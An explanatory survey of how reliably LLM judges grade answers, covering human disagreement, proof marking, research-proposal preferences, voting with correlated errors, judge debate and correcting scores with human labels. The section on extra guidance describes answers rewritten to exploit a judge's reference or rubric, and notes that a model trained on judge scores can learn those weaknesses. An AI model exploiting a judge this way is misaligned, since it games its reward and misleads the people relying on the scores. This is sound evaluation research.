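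Some answers are ambiguous even when the question has a known solution. For 553 of the 600 answers in the exam task, at least 90% of the 60 judge set-ups gave the same verdict. On the other 47, changing the model changed 36.5% of verdicts, compared with 4.1% across all 600. Changing the prompt changed 17.5% of verdicts on the 47 and 2.5% overall. The 47 answers make up 8% of the total but account for about 70% of the verdicts that changed with the model.

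The high disagreement rate was partly inevitable, because the researchers chose these answers for the disagreement they caused among the judges. But if just under 90% of set-ups agree on an answer, two set-ups drawn at random will disagree on it about 18% of the time, which is half the observed rate.

### What accuracy means when people disagree

Suppose 70% of people would call a certain kind of remark toxic and 30% would not. Two people picked at random would agree 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. A judge that always returns "toxic" would agree with a random person 70% of the time, which is more often than people agree with each other, but only because it always gives the majority answer. This may partly explain why GPT-4 matched people on MT-Bench slightly more often than they matched each other.

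Now suppose that three people label each remark and the evaluator treats the majority label as correct. A majority of three random people would choose "toxic" about 78% of the time, so the judge that always returns "toxic" would score 78%. It loses the other 22 points because so few people label each remark. With five labellers per remark, the same judge would score 84%.

An accuracy of 75% can be poor on arithmetic but close to the maximum on toxicity. To interpret it, an evaluator needs to know how often people agree on the same items. If people split almost evenly on an item, the share who hold each view may be more useful than a single correct label.

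### Cases that are easy for people but hard for judges

If LLM judges struggled on the same items as people, human disagreement would show where not to trust them. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they do, using 1,600 news summaries. Eight people had rated each summary from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. Seventeen small open models, with 0.8 to 14 billion parameters, rated the same summaries.

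A low rating doesn't show that a summary was hard to judge, since the summary may simply be bad. The researchers separated the two with a statistical model from educational testing, the many-facet Rasch model:

log [P(c + 1) / P(c)] = θᵢ − ρᵣ − δ_d − τ_c

The left side gives the odds that a rater picks score c + 1 instead of c. θᵢ is the quality of the summary, ρᵣ is how strict the rater is, δ_d is how hard it is to score well on that criterion, and τ_c is how hard it is to move from score c to c + 1. The researchers fitted the model separately to the human and LLM ratings.

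The fitted model predicts each rater's rating. The paper defines residual hardness as the average distance between the predicted and actual ratings. If the model predicts ratings of 4.2, 3.8 and 4.0 from three raters and they give 5, 2 and 4, the distances are 0.8, 1.8 and 0, so the residual hardness is 0.87.

People and LLM judges agreed moderately about which summaries were good (rank correlation 0.371) but barely agreed about which items were hard to rate (0.089). When the researchers kept only the three expert raters and the seven judges with at least 7 billion parameters, the correlation for quality rose to 0.688, but the correlation for hardness was still only 0.092.

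The researchers then called an item hard for a group if its residual hardness was above that group's median:

| Criterion | Hard for people | Hard for judges |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 50.8% | 74.7% |
| Coherence | 57.3% | 34.8% |
| Relevance | 43.0% | 41.6% |
| Fluency | 48.9% | 48.9% |

About half of the items count as hard for each group by definition, so the table can show where the difficulty lies but not how much there is. Judges had relatively more trouble with consistency, which requires comparing a summary with its source, and with summaries made of sentences copied from the article. For those copied summaries, 52% of items were hard for judges and 39% for people.

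Residual hardness measures unstable ratings, so it can miss mistakes that all the judges share. Coherence may have seemed "easy" only because the judges all rated it in the same wrong way. The models were also all small, and different items may be hard for larger ones.

### Marking mathematical proofs

Proofs are a good test of LLM judges because they are hard to check but leave less room for opinion than judging toxicity does. One wrong step can invalidate everything after it, and a proof with a serious gap may still look convincing.

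For *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected 224 high-school students' answers to 14 exam problems on topics such as trigonometry, sequences and derivatives. Each judge received the problem, a reference solution with marks for each step, and the student's answer, and had to analyse the steps before giving a total mark. The researchers also had language models write 224 student-style answers to the same problems, and had experts mark those too.

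| Judge | Student answers: exact mark | Student answers: off by 2 or more | LLM answers: exact mark | LLM answers: off by 2 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 37.9% | 26.3% | 57.8% | 17.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.7% | 28.7% | 67.6% | 12.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.9% | 41.1% | 51.6% | 26.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25.9% | 48.7% | 37.4% | 43.4% |

No judge matched the expert's mark exactly on more than 38% of the student answers. A second human marker matched it on 82% of a sample of 50 answers and was never off by two or more marks, so a vague marking scheme can't explain the judges' results.

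Mao and colleagues looked at the 64 answers on which Gemini was at least two marks off. In 26, the main problem was how heavily to penalise an error. Gemini often gave partial credit for work after a calculation mistake when the marking scheme gave none. Another 20 involved gaps in the logic, such as a missing condition, which Gemini usually penalised too lightly. In the other 18, unusual formatting or skipped steps led Gemini to misgrade the answer. Gemini seems to have given credit for answers that were roughly right, while the experts followed the scheme.

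The researchers suggest that judges do better on LLM answers than on student answers because models make more predictable mistakes. They had a small model, Qwen3-8B, predict the next step in passages that contained errors. On a predictability scale from 0 to 1, LLM answers scored about 0.33 and student answers about 0.11. Rewriting the surface style of the answers did not close the gap, so the cause is probably the reasoning rather than the wording. A different spread of marks might also contribute, since entirely right or entirely wrong answers are easier to mark exactly.

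### Why other proof studies look more encouraging

Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, found that cheap judges could match expensive ones. The test used AI-written proofs for 30 olympiad problems, which experts had graded from 0 to 7. Judges received a reference solution and could give a score of 0, 1, 6 or 7, with 6 or more counting as a pass. These are the results on 200 proofs:

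| Judge | Agreement on pass or fail | Cohen's kappa | Rank correlation with expert grades | Cost of 200 verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87.5% | 0.716 | 0.623 | $0.32 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 86.0% | 0.664 | 0.660 | $0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.5% | 0.680 | 0.715 | $32.45 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (default) | 84.0% | 0.655 | 0.714 | $7.07 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 79.5% | 0.568 | 0.676 | $0.71 |
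| Failing every proof | 71.5% | 0 | n/a | $0 |

GPT-OSS's score came from the best of its four runs, and the average across all four was 85.1%. Even using that average, GPT-OSS is unlikely to be more than about four points worse than Opus, which costs a hundred times as much. The differences are too small to rank the top judges. On the full set of 1,000 proofs, DeepSeek led GPT-OSS by 87.3% to 84.2%.

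These judges still made serious mistakes. In the full set, experts had failed 28% of the proofs that GPT-OSS passed and about 19% of those that DeepSeek passed. The expensive judges also ranked the proofs more accurately, so they may be worth paying for when the evaluator needs more than a pass or a fail.

Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, used the full scale from 0 to 7. They took correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and added errors, each chosen to lose particular marks, to produce 48 solutions. They tested 20 models, some both with and without a reference solution and marking scheme.

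Two experts agreed with each other more closely than any model agreed with them. They gave the same grade to 58% of the solutions and were within one point on 85%. Their quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises disagreements by the square of their size, was 0.76.

Differences in set-up explain much of the contrast between the studies:

| | Mao and colleagues | Grayzel | Ospanov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
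| Who wrote the proofs | Students, with LLM answers for comparison | Language models | People who added errors to correct proofs |
| What the judge received | Reference and marking scheme | Reference | Both or neither |
| Verdict | Total mark | Pass or fail | Grade from 0 to 7 |
| Agreement between experts | 82% exact | Not measured | 58% exact |

The scoring scale matters because pass-or-fail verdicts hide many errors. If an expert gives a proof 2 out of 7 and a judge gives it 5, the judge is off by three points, but both scores count as fails. A judge can therefore agree with experts on 87% of pass-or-fail verdicts and still be bad at awarding marks.

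A judge's accuracy also depends on who wrote the proof. Mao and colleagues used the same problems and marking scheme for LLM and student answers, and Gemini's exact agreement was 30 points higher on the LLM answers. DeepSeek's was only 11 points higher, and DeepSeek was badly wrong on over 40% of each kind. Grayzel's results come from AI-written proofs, so they don't show that a cheap model can mark schoolwork.

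The cheap judges probably did about as well as the expensive ones because they had a reference solution. Grayzel cites a similar study in which judges had no reference solution, and the cheap ones were about 10% less accurate than the best models. But the judges of the student answers had both a reference solution and a marking scheme, so these aids don't make a judge accurate on every kind of proof.

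### Professional knowledge

In law and medicine, an answer can seem right to a general reader but contain an important mistake. *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024) compared LLM judges with ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists on pairs of answers to 25 requests in each field. The LLM judges agreed with the experts' overall preferences 68% of the time in dietetics and 64% in mental health, where random choice would give about 50%. Current models may do better.

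A Polish legal exam shows how fluent writing can hide professional errors. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) tested three models on the exam for the National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. The models had to write a judgment on a set of facts. The official committee marked their work, and so did GPT-4o, using the committee's criteria.

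All three models failed the written part, and GPT-4o's marks often differed from the committee's. The researchers report that the models cited legal provisions incorrectly and argued weakly. Sixty of the 100 marks were for using the right laws and connecting the facts to a conclusion, and only ten for vocabulary, clarity and general style. GPT-4o received the criteria and the judgment but not the text of the law, so it had to check citations from memory. The test is too small to measure how well LLM judges mark legal work, but an LLM judge without the relevant statutes is likely to miss incorrect citations elsewhere.

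### Judging research proposals

Verdicts on research ideas are even harder to check, because nobody knows in advance which project will succeed. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could predict which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher would prefer.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 prompts that each described a research problem. Ten researchers with six months to four years of AI safety experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four researchers worked on each prompt. They scored the proposals alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

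Baig and colleagues checked how often each researcher's preferences matched those of the two researchers in the other discussion pair:

| Researcher's confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

The paper emphasises the rise in agreement from 53% to 68%, but this reflects both discussion and a filter for strong confidence. Overall agreement after discussion was 49%, no better than chance, so discussion alone didn't help. Among confident researchers, agreement rose from 59% to 68%, but each figure is based on only about 70 comparisons.

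The benchmark therefore keeps only pairs where one researcher was strongly confident after discussion and scored the proposals at least two points apart. Limiting how often any proposal could appear left 92 pairs. Other researchers agreed with these labels an estimated 77% of the time. Agreement was 83% on the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals.

The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed with the labels on 60% of pairs. The others scored as low as about 41%, and nearly all were too close to 50% to distinguish from guessing. With so few pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten points, so Fable's lead is uncertain.

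Fable scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different prompts. Together with its overall score, this implies that it got only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs right, where both proposals answered the same prompt, compared with the half expected from guessing.

Baig and colleagues found a likely reason. The rubric told judges not to focus on how well a proposal answered its prompt. But the prompt still seemed to drive 42% of the models' explanations on same-prompt pairs, compared with 5% on the other pairs. When the researchers removed the prompt, the models' accuracy on the 18 pairs rose by 17 points.

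Raising reasoning effort from low to maximum increased Fable's score from 48% to 60%, but most other models gained little. Examples of researchers' preferences helped some models but not others. The models often used the examples to work out which techniques a particular researcher liked, which wouldn't help them judge a new kind of proposal.

General ability doesn't guarantee good judgment on this test. Baig and colleagues report that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general benchmarks for AI agents.

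The benchmark measures agreement with researchers' preferences, and the researchers may be wrong about which projects would work. A commenter on the *TASTE* post on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the researchers nor the models had a fair chance to form a considered opinion. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and the models wrote little and couldn't search the web. With more time, the researchers might agree more often, and some of the labels might change.

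### Long and crowded inputs

Long inputs give a judge more chances to make a mistake. Suppose a judge checks a record of 50 actions by an AI agent and wrongly flags 2% of sound actions. If these errors are independent, it will flag at least one action in 64% of flawless records (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). A judge that is accurate on single actions can therefore be poor at deciding whether a whole record is sound.

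Finding the action that caused a failure is also hard for LLM judges. Before special training, the better of the two Qwen judges in *Auditing Failure Attribution* found it only about half the time.

An input can also contain a lot of material meant to help the judge, such as reference answers and rubrics. *Curse of Knowledge* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied how this material can mislead a judge. The study started with 1,056 pairs of answers from 12 kinds of task and tested six judges. On these pairs, a reference answer raised accuracy by between 0.6 and 4.7 points, and a rubric changed it by between −0.3 and +3.3.

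The researchers then had another model rewrite the worse answer in each pair so that it took advantage of the reference or the rubric. With a reference answer, DeepSeek-V3's accuracy had risen by 4.7 points on the original pairs, but on the rewritten ones it fell by 1.7. The paper describes five ways in which extra guidance can mislead:

| Bias | How it might look |
|---|---|
| Format | A wrong proof scores well because it uses the same phrases as the reference, such as "let x be" |
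| Solution fixation | A correct proof loses marks because it uses a different method |
| Stereotype amplification | A character profile leads the judge to reward clichéd behaviour that doesn't fit the scene |
| Criteria loophole | The rubric doesn't mention factual accuracy, so the judge overlooks an invented fact |
| Criteria entanglement | A vivid style raises the score for plot as well |

Li and colleagues tested these biases on 400 answers to harder tasks in olympiad mathematics, creative writing and role-play. Attacks based on solution fixation succeeded more than 45% of the time against QwQ-32B, a reasoning model. The researchers conclude that the biases grow with task complexity and that reasoning models are more vulnerable to them.

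The evidence that extra guidance can mislead a judge is stronger than the evidence that the problem grows with task complexity. Results from the easier and harder tasks can't be compared directly because the tests used different models to write the attacks and different measures of success. The researchers measured accuracy on the easier tasks, but on the harder ones they counted an attack as successful if the judge no longer found a mathematical error or if its score for a piece of writing rose by a set amount.

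The altered answers were also designed to fool the judge, so the success rates don't show how often ordinary answers would fool it. The rates are more relevant when a developer trains a model on the judge's scores, because the model can learn to exploit the same weaknesses.

### Controls for complex tasks

Splitting a complex verdict into smaller questions with checkable answers often helps. Karp and colleagues did this for the formal requirements of a legal appeal. They had models extract facts such as the filing date, the date of the contract notice and the fee paid, and a program then calculated whether the appeal was filed on time. On 101 cases, GPT-4.1 answered the yes-or-no questions with 98.6% accuracy.

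Some of that accuracy was easy because certain answers were rare. For example, only 4% of the appeals were late. GPT-4.1 did worst at deciding whether there were clear grounds to close the case without a full judgment, which takes more interpretation. An evaluator can divide up the work of judging legal answers in a similar way. A program can check whether each cited article exists, an LLM judge with the text of the law can check whether the article supports the claim, and a lawyer can assess the overall argument.

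Smaller questions also make the input shorter. Kumar and colleagues found that a judge can catch almost as many errors when it sees only the relevant part of a source. For an agent's record, the evaluator could ask about each requirement separately and include only the relevant actions. This could leave out an earlier action that explains a later one, so the evaluator should compare some of these verdicts with verdicts on full records.

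A marking scheme should cover the mistakes that judges tend to make. The errors Mao and colleagues found suggest that it should state when an answer earns no credit, how to mark the steps after a calculation error, and which missing conditions cost marks. To reduce solution fixation, it should also give full marks to any valid method. None of this guarantees accurate marking, since the judges of the student answers made mistakes even with a detailed scheme. Before using a judge on students' work, the evaluator should test it on student answers, because results on LLM answers may overstate its accuracy.

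A simpler verdict can also help. If a proof only has to pass or fail, asking for an exact mark adds errors that don't affect the decision.

When the exact grade matters, another option is to have the judge defend each possible grade before choosing one. Ospanov and colleagues built a system called MABGrader that does this. A model first writes a justification for every grade from 0 to 7. The same model then rates how fair one of these grades is, and the system repeats this step, choosing each time which grade to examine next. After rating every grade once, it picks the grade with the highest value of

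average rating + c × √(2 ln t / N)

where t is the number of the current round, N is how often the model has already rated that grade, and c controls how much the system explores. The second term favours grades with few ratings. Suppose that, in round 10 with c = 0.25, grade 5 has an average of 0.75 from two ratings and grade 4 has a single rating of 0.75. Their values are about 1.13 and 1.29, so the system examines grade 4 again. Ospanov and colleagues report that MABGrader's quadratic weighted kappa was 26.4% higher than that of an earlier system, ProofGrader, and its grading error 14% lower. The cost is many more calls to the model for each proof.

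Finally, evaluators can have people assess the cases that a judge is likely to get wrong. Cong and colleagues trained a simple classifier to find items that were easy for people but hard for judges. It used features such as the wording and length of the article and summary, how much the summary condensed the article, and how many digits and negations it contained. These features partly predicted which items fit that description, and an evaluator can calculate them before calling the judge.

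Human review is most useful on items that people find easy. When people disagree on an item, one person's verdict may be no more reliable than the judge's. In the *TASTE* study, a typical researcher's preferences matched those of other researchers about half the time. For items like these, the evaluator needs several qualified reviewers who can report their confidence, and should record an item as unresolved if the reviewers still disagree.

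## When several judges or repeated votes help

An evaluator who doesn't trust one LLM judge can ask several judges, or ask one judge several times, and take the majority verdict. The majority is more accurate than a single vote only if the votes tend to be wrong on different items.

### Majority voting and independent errors

Suppose three judges are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, meaning that one judge's mistake doesn't change the chance that the others are wrong. All three are right 0.7³ = 34.3% of the time, and exactly two are right 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 44.1% of the time, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. The Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785 that the accuracy of such a vote approaches 100% as more voters join, provided that each is right more than half the time.

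If all three judges are wrong on the same 30% of items, the majority is right only 70% of the time and two of the votes are wasted. The beta-binomial model covers the cases in between. It gives each item its own probability that a vote on it will be correct, close to 1 for easy items and close to 0 for misleading ones. Votes on the same item share that probability, so errors cluster on the misleading items. The probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters:

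α = p × s and β = (1 − p) × s, where s = 1/ρ − 1

Here p is the average accuracy of a single vote and ρ is the error correlation, from 0 (independent errors) to 1 (identical errors). If p is 0.7 and ρ is 0.5, then s = 1, α = 0.7 and β = 0.3. The first vote on an item is right 70% of the time. If it is right, the item is probably easy, so the next vote is right (α + 1)/(s + 1) = 85% of the time. After two correct votes, the third is right (α + 2)/(s + 2) = 90% of the time.

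All three votes are therefore right 0.7 × 0.85 × 0.9 = 53.55% of the time, and exactly two are right 3 × 0.7 × 0.85 × 0.1 = 17.85% of the time. The majority is right about 71.4% of the time, so most of the benefit of voting has gone. Higher correlations remove nearly all of it:

| Error correlation | One vote | Three votes | Five votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 78.4% | 83.7% |
| 0.5 | 70% | 71.4% | 71.9% |
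| 0.7 | 70% | 70.4% | 70.6% |
| 0.95 | 70% | 70.0% | 70.0% |

### Asking the same judge again

The last two rows resemble what happens when one model votes repeatedly. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang and colleagues sampled several verdicts from each judge at a temperature of 0.7, which lets the replies vary. On LLMBar, the error correlation ranged from 0.944 to 0.972 for the Qwen3 models and from 0.664 to 0.706 for the MiniMax models.

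Predictions that assumed independent errors missed the panels' real accuracy by a median of 7.8 percentage points on LLMBar and 9.3 on PandaLM. The beta-binomial predictions missed by only 0.8 and 0.4 points. This test slightly favors the beta-binomial predictions, because the researchers estimated ρ from the same votes.

With Qwen3-1.7B as the judge, accuracy on LLMBar was 46.3% with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. This small gain is poor evidence that voting helps, because it amounts to eight items out of 419 and is probably due to chance. Each item offers two answers, so 46.3% is below the 50% expected from guessing, and a majority vote of five independent judgments at that accuracy would have lowered accuracy to about 43%.

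Repeated votes correlate strongly because they come from the same model reading the same prompt, so a bias or a gap in the model's knowledge affects every run.

### Panels of different models

In *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024), Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues proposed using a panel of smaller models from different developers instead of one large judge. Their panel consisted of Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5. It checked answers to factual questions against reference answers, and the researchers compared its majority verdicts with human ones using Cohen's kappa:

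| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Best panel member alone | 0.749 | 0.902 | 0.873 |
| Panel | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

The panel beat GPT-4 at between a seventh and an eighth of the cost, but its best member alone did almost as well as the full panel, and slightly better on HotpotQA. GPT-4's score on Natural Questions also rose from 0.627 to 0.725 when it was prompted not to overthink. The results show that small models can judge whether answers match references, but they are weaker evidence that voting helps.

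Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested a larger panel of nine models from seven families. For most of the test, the judges read two sentences and decided whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The correct label was the majority choice of 100 people. Kohli converted the average correlation between pairs of judges, φ, into a number of effective votes:

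effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

A panel of nine judges whose errors were correlated at φ = 0.391 was equivalent to only 2.18 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation can't raise that number above 1/φ, or about 2.6. The panel was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for its best member and a predicted 94% if the errors had been independent. On two other sets of sentence problems, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Even when the judges were unanimous, 9.1% of their verdicts were wrong.

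An evaluator usually doesn't know in advance which judge is best, though. The nine judges' average accuracy was 67.5%, so the panel did 4.5 percentage points better than an evaluator could expect from picking one judge at random. A panel can therefore protect against a bad choice of judge even if it can't beat the best one.

Choosing models from different families helps less than one might expect. In Kohli's data, the average correlation was 0.39 between families and about 0.44 within them, and the most correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.60), came from different families. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that accurate models share more of their errors, so a panel of the strongest judges may be especially redundant. Yang and colleagues found that mixed-family panels were less accurate than they would be if their errors were independent. According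 to *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), errors correlate even between LLM judges and decision models, which write no text.

Adding judges helps little once their votes are this redundant. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, tested 32 judges on the same kinds of sentence problems and found that together they were worth only 2.0 to 2.2 effective votes. In a search for better panels of five and seven judges, replacing one or two of the most accurate judges with weaker but less similar ones raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points.

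Voting can help even when the number of effective votes is low. In *SynthAVE*, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) had seven models check product details, such as whether a description supports the colour "silver", using three prompts each. The 21 combinations of model and prompt were worth about 2.6 effective votes, yet none of them did better than the majority vote. Three models with one prompt reached 91.8% accuracy, compared with 89.9% for one model with three prompts.

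However, the *SynthAVE* labels favour the majority vote. On 89% of items, the vote matched the data generator's label, and the researchers accepted that label without human review. A judge that correctly disagreed on one of these items would have been marked wrong. A human expert audited 400 of them and overturned 3% of the labels.

### Why averaging scores can still help

Vaugrante and Hagendorff report a more encouraging result for sentiment and toxicity ratings. Averaging the scores of three different models cut the average bias by 37% for sentiment and 35% for toxicity, or about 0.03 and 0.06 points on the seven-point scale. Part of the benefit came from varying the prompts and scales as well as the models. When only the models varied, the reductions were 28% and 19%. Using more than three judges brought little further improvement.

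This doesn't contradict the voting results, because bias here means how far a judge's average rating is from the human average over hundreds of sentences. Suppose three judges' ratings are on average 0.3 points too high, 0.1 too high and 0.2 too low. Their combined average is less than 0.1 points too high. If all three were 0.2 points too high, averaging them would not reduce the bias.

Opposite biases can cancel even when the judges' errors are perfectly correlated, because correlation ignores a constant difference between raters. Take two judges rating three sentences:

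| | Sentence 1 | Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge | +0.6 | +0.3 | 0.0 | +0.3 |
| Strict judge | 0.0 | −0.3 | −0.6 | −0.3 |
| Average of the two | +0.3 | 0.0 | −0.3 | 0.0 |

The average bias disappears, but two of the three sentences still have the wrong score. A majority vote on whether an answer is correct depends on these errors on individual items. If two of three judges miss the same faulty step in a proof, the panel accepts it, however strict the third judge is.

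Averaging is therefore most useful for leaderboards, where a judge's general strictness can distort the scores. *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) gets this benefit without having every judge grade every answer. It rotates the judges so that each grades an equal share and their differences in strictness cancel out.

A test on MT-Bench used five models as both contestants and judges, with five judge calls allowed per question. A single judge disagreed with the full panel about the top model in 51% of repeated trials. Rotating the judges reduced this to 20%. Having all five judges grade the same answer reduced it only to 27%, because that left fewer judge calls for other answers. These figures measure agreement with the full panel, whose ranking may itself be wrong if all five judges share a bias.

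### Debate between judges

Judges can also see one another's arguments before settling on a verdict. Yang and colleagues paired judges for up to three rounds of rebuttal on LLMBar. Accuracy rose by 31.7 points between the first round and the final verdict when Qwen3-1.7B debated GLM-5.1, and by 24.3 points, to 89.7%, when Qwen3-4B debated GLM-5.1. Pairs from the same model family and pairs of strong judges gained 0.5 to 5 points.

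The large gains can't be credited to debate because, as described earlier, unreadable first-round replies counted as votes for answer A. Suppose a judge picks the right answer 90% of the time, but 60% of its first replies are unreadable. If A is correct half the time, the recorded first-round accuracy is 0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 50% = 66%. If every later reply is readable, accuracy rises to 90% without the judge changing any of its choices. Even taken at face value, the 89.7% is no better than the 90.0% GLM-5.1 scored alone.

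Other tests are less favourable to debate. In *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026), groups of three small judges criticised one another's correct-or-incorrect verdicts. Every group did worse than its strongest member, with the best groups falling short by 0.7 to 3.3 points. Laddha and colleagues suggest that a confident wrong verdict can mislead a judge that was right. Simple voting barely helped, with the best three-judge panel scoring 89.61% and the best single judge 89.55%.

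Debate can also make verdicts less stable. In *Judging with Many Minds* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a 32-billion-parameter Qwen judge gave the same MT-Bench verdict in both answer orders 77% of the time before debating. After one round with a critic, this fell to between 59% and 75%, depending on the critic model. The prompt encouraged the critic to disagree, so some of the drop may come from random changes of verdict rather than stronger position bias. A meta-judge, which reads several independent judgments and writes its own, was less affected by bias.

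An evaluator considering debate should compare it with a majority vote that uses the same number of model calls. On question-answering tasks, *Debate or Vote* (2025) found that majority voting alone accounted for most of the gains that researchers had attributed to debate.

### Estimating error correlation before buying more votes

A small pilot can show whether more votes are worth the cost. The evaluator has each candidate judge grade the same labelled items and records which verdicts are wrong. In Kohli's data, the estimate of effective votes settled at about 200 to 300 items. For two judges with error rates e₁ and e₂, the correlation is

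φ = (share of items both get wrong − e₁ × e₂) / √(e₁(1 − e₁) × e₂(1 − e₂))

Suppose two judges each get 60 of 200 items wrong, an error rate of 30%. If their errors were independent, they would both be wrong on about 18 items. If they are both wrong on 39, the correlation between their errors, φ, is (0.195 − 0.09)/0.21 = 0.5. For a larger panel, the evaluator averages φ over all pairs and puts it into the formula for effective votes. At an average φ of 0.5, three judges count as 1.5 independent votes and ten count as 1.8, so the last seven add only about 0.3 votes.

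The evaluator should also take the panel's majority vote on the pilot items, because the number of effective votes alone doesn't show whether a panel will beat its best member. For a fair comparison, the evaluator can choose the best judge on half of the items and compare it with the panel on the other half.

The agreement rate between one judge's runs limits how much repeated voting can change its verdicts, and measuring it needs no labels. If all five runs agree on 95% of items, the majority can differ from a single run on at most 5%. But a judge whose runs agree can still be unstable in other ways. When Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026) lowered Qwen3.6-27B's temperature from 1 to 0 in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, the chance that two identical calls would disagree fell from 35% to under 1%, but the variation caused by rewording the prompt rose nearly fivefold. The pilot should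 therefore include different prompts and both answer orders, with several runs of each.

A pilot should also use the same rule for ties as the real evaluation. If a judge votes twice in each order and always picks the answer shown first, the vote is tied 2–2, and the evaluator can leave it undecided or settle it with a coin toss. In the same study, changing only this rule shifted the estimated effect of temperature on accuracy by 9.8 points. The researchers also used pilot calls to choose between a single call and a vote in five settings. On 120 new items, the option they chose beat the other by an average of 5.9 points.

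## Checking and correcting judge scores with human labels

An evaluator can use human labels to find and correct a mistake that all the judges on a panel make. The panel can't remove such a mistake, and comparing the judges with one another won't reveal it. People grade a sample of the answers, the evaluator compares their verdicts with the judge's, and the differences show how far to adjust the judge's score on all the other answers.

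### How judge errors distort a comparison

The judge that Lee and colleagues used as an example accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. Its sensitivity, the share of correct answers it accepts, is therefore 0.90, and its specificity, the share of wrong answers it rejects, is 0.70. The score that a judge reports for a system is

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

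Suppose this judge grades system A, which is correct 60% of the time, and system B, which is correct 50% of the time. The last column shows what happens if B's mistakes are unusually convincing, so that the judge catches only half of them:

| | System A | System B | System B with convincing mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rate | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| Sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Specificity | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
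| Observed rate | 66% | 60% | 70% |

With equal error rates, A's ten-point lead shrinks to six points but the order is right. With unequal ones, B overtakes A.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) prove in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that, for questions with two possible answers, the order can even reverse completely when the systems are better than the judge. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and grades by comparing each system's answers with its own. Systems C and D both get those 80 right, and of the 20 the judge gets wrong, C gets 5 right and D gets 15. Two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question always match, so the judge accepts C's 15 mistakes and D's 5, and rejects their correct answers to those 20 questions. C scores 95 and D scores 85, although their true scores are 85 and 95.

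When Dorner and colleagues used Llama 3 70B's answers to grade ten leading models on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, the ranking changed a lot but did not fully reverse. Even a judge that agrees with people on 90% of answers can put two systems in the wrong order if the systems are less than 20 points apart.

### Correcting for sensitivity and specificity

If the evaluator knows the two rates, the distortion is easy to undo. Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives

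observed rate = true rate × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

and solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, which have the same problem. The correction gives (0.66 + 0.70 − 1) / 0.60 = 0.60 for system A and (0.60 + 0.70 − 1) / 0.60 = 0.50 for system B.

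When B's mistakes are convincing, the evaluator has to correct B's score using the judge's specificity on B's answers, which gives (0.70 + 0.50 − 1) / 0.40 = 0.50. Using the specificity of 0.70 from A's answers would put B at 67% and widen its false lead over A from four points to nearly seven.

The denominator, known as Youden's J, measures how well the judge separates correct answers from wrong ones. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that accepts both kinds equally often. Dividing by J multiplies any error in the numerator by about 1.7 when J is 0.6 and by ten when J is 0.1. J is also an estimate, and errors in it have a larger effect when it is small.

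*LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, from AICET, a centre at the National University of Singapore, reports that modelling each judge's sensitivity and specificity reduced the largest error in the scores to 1.2%, half that of the paper's best 14-model ensemble. The correction required human labels for only five datasets.

### Confidence intervals

Lee and colleagues worked out how uncertain a corrected score is. Leaving out small adjustments, its variance is

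[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + t² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / J²

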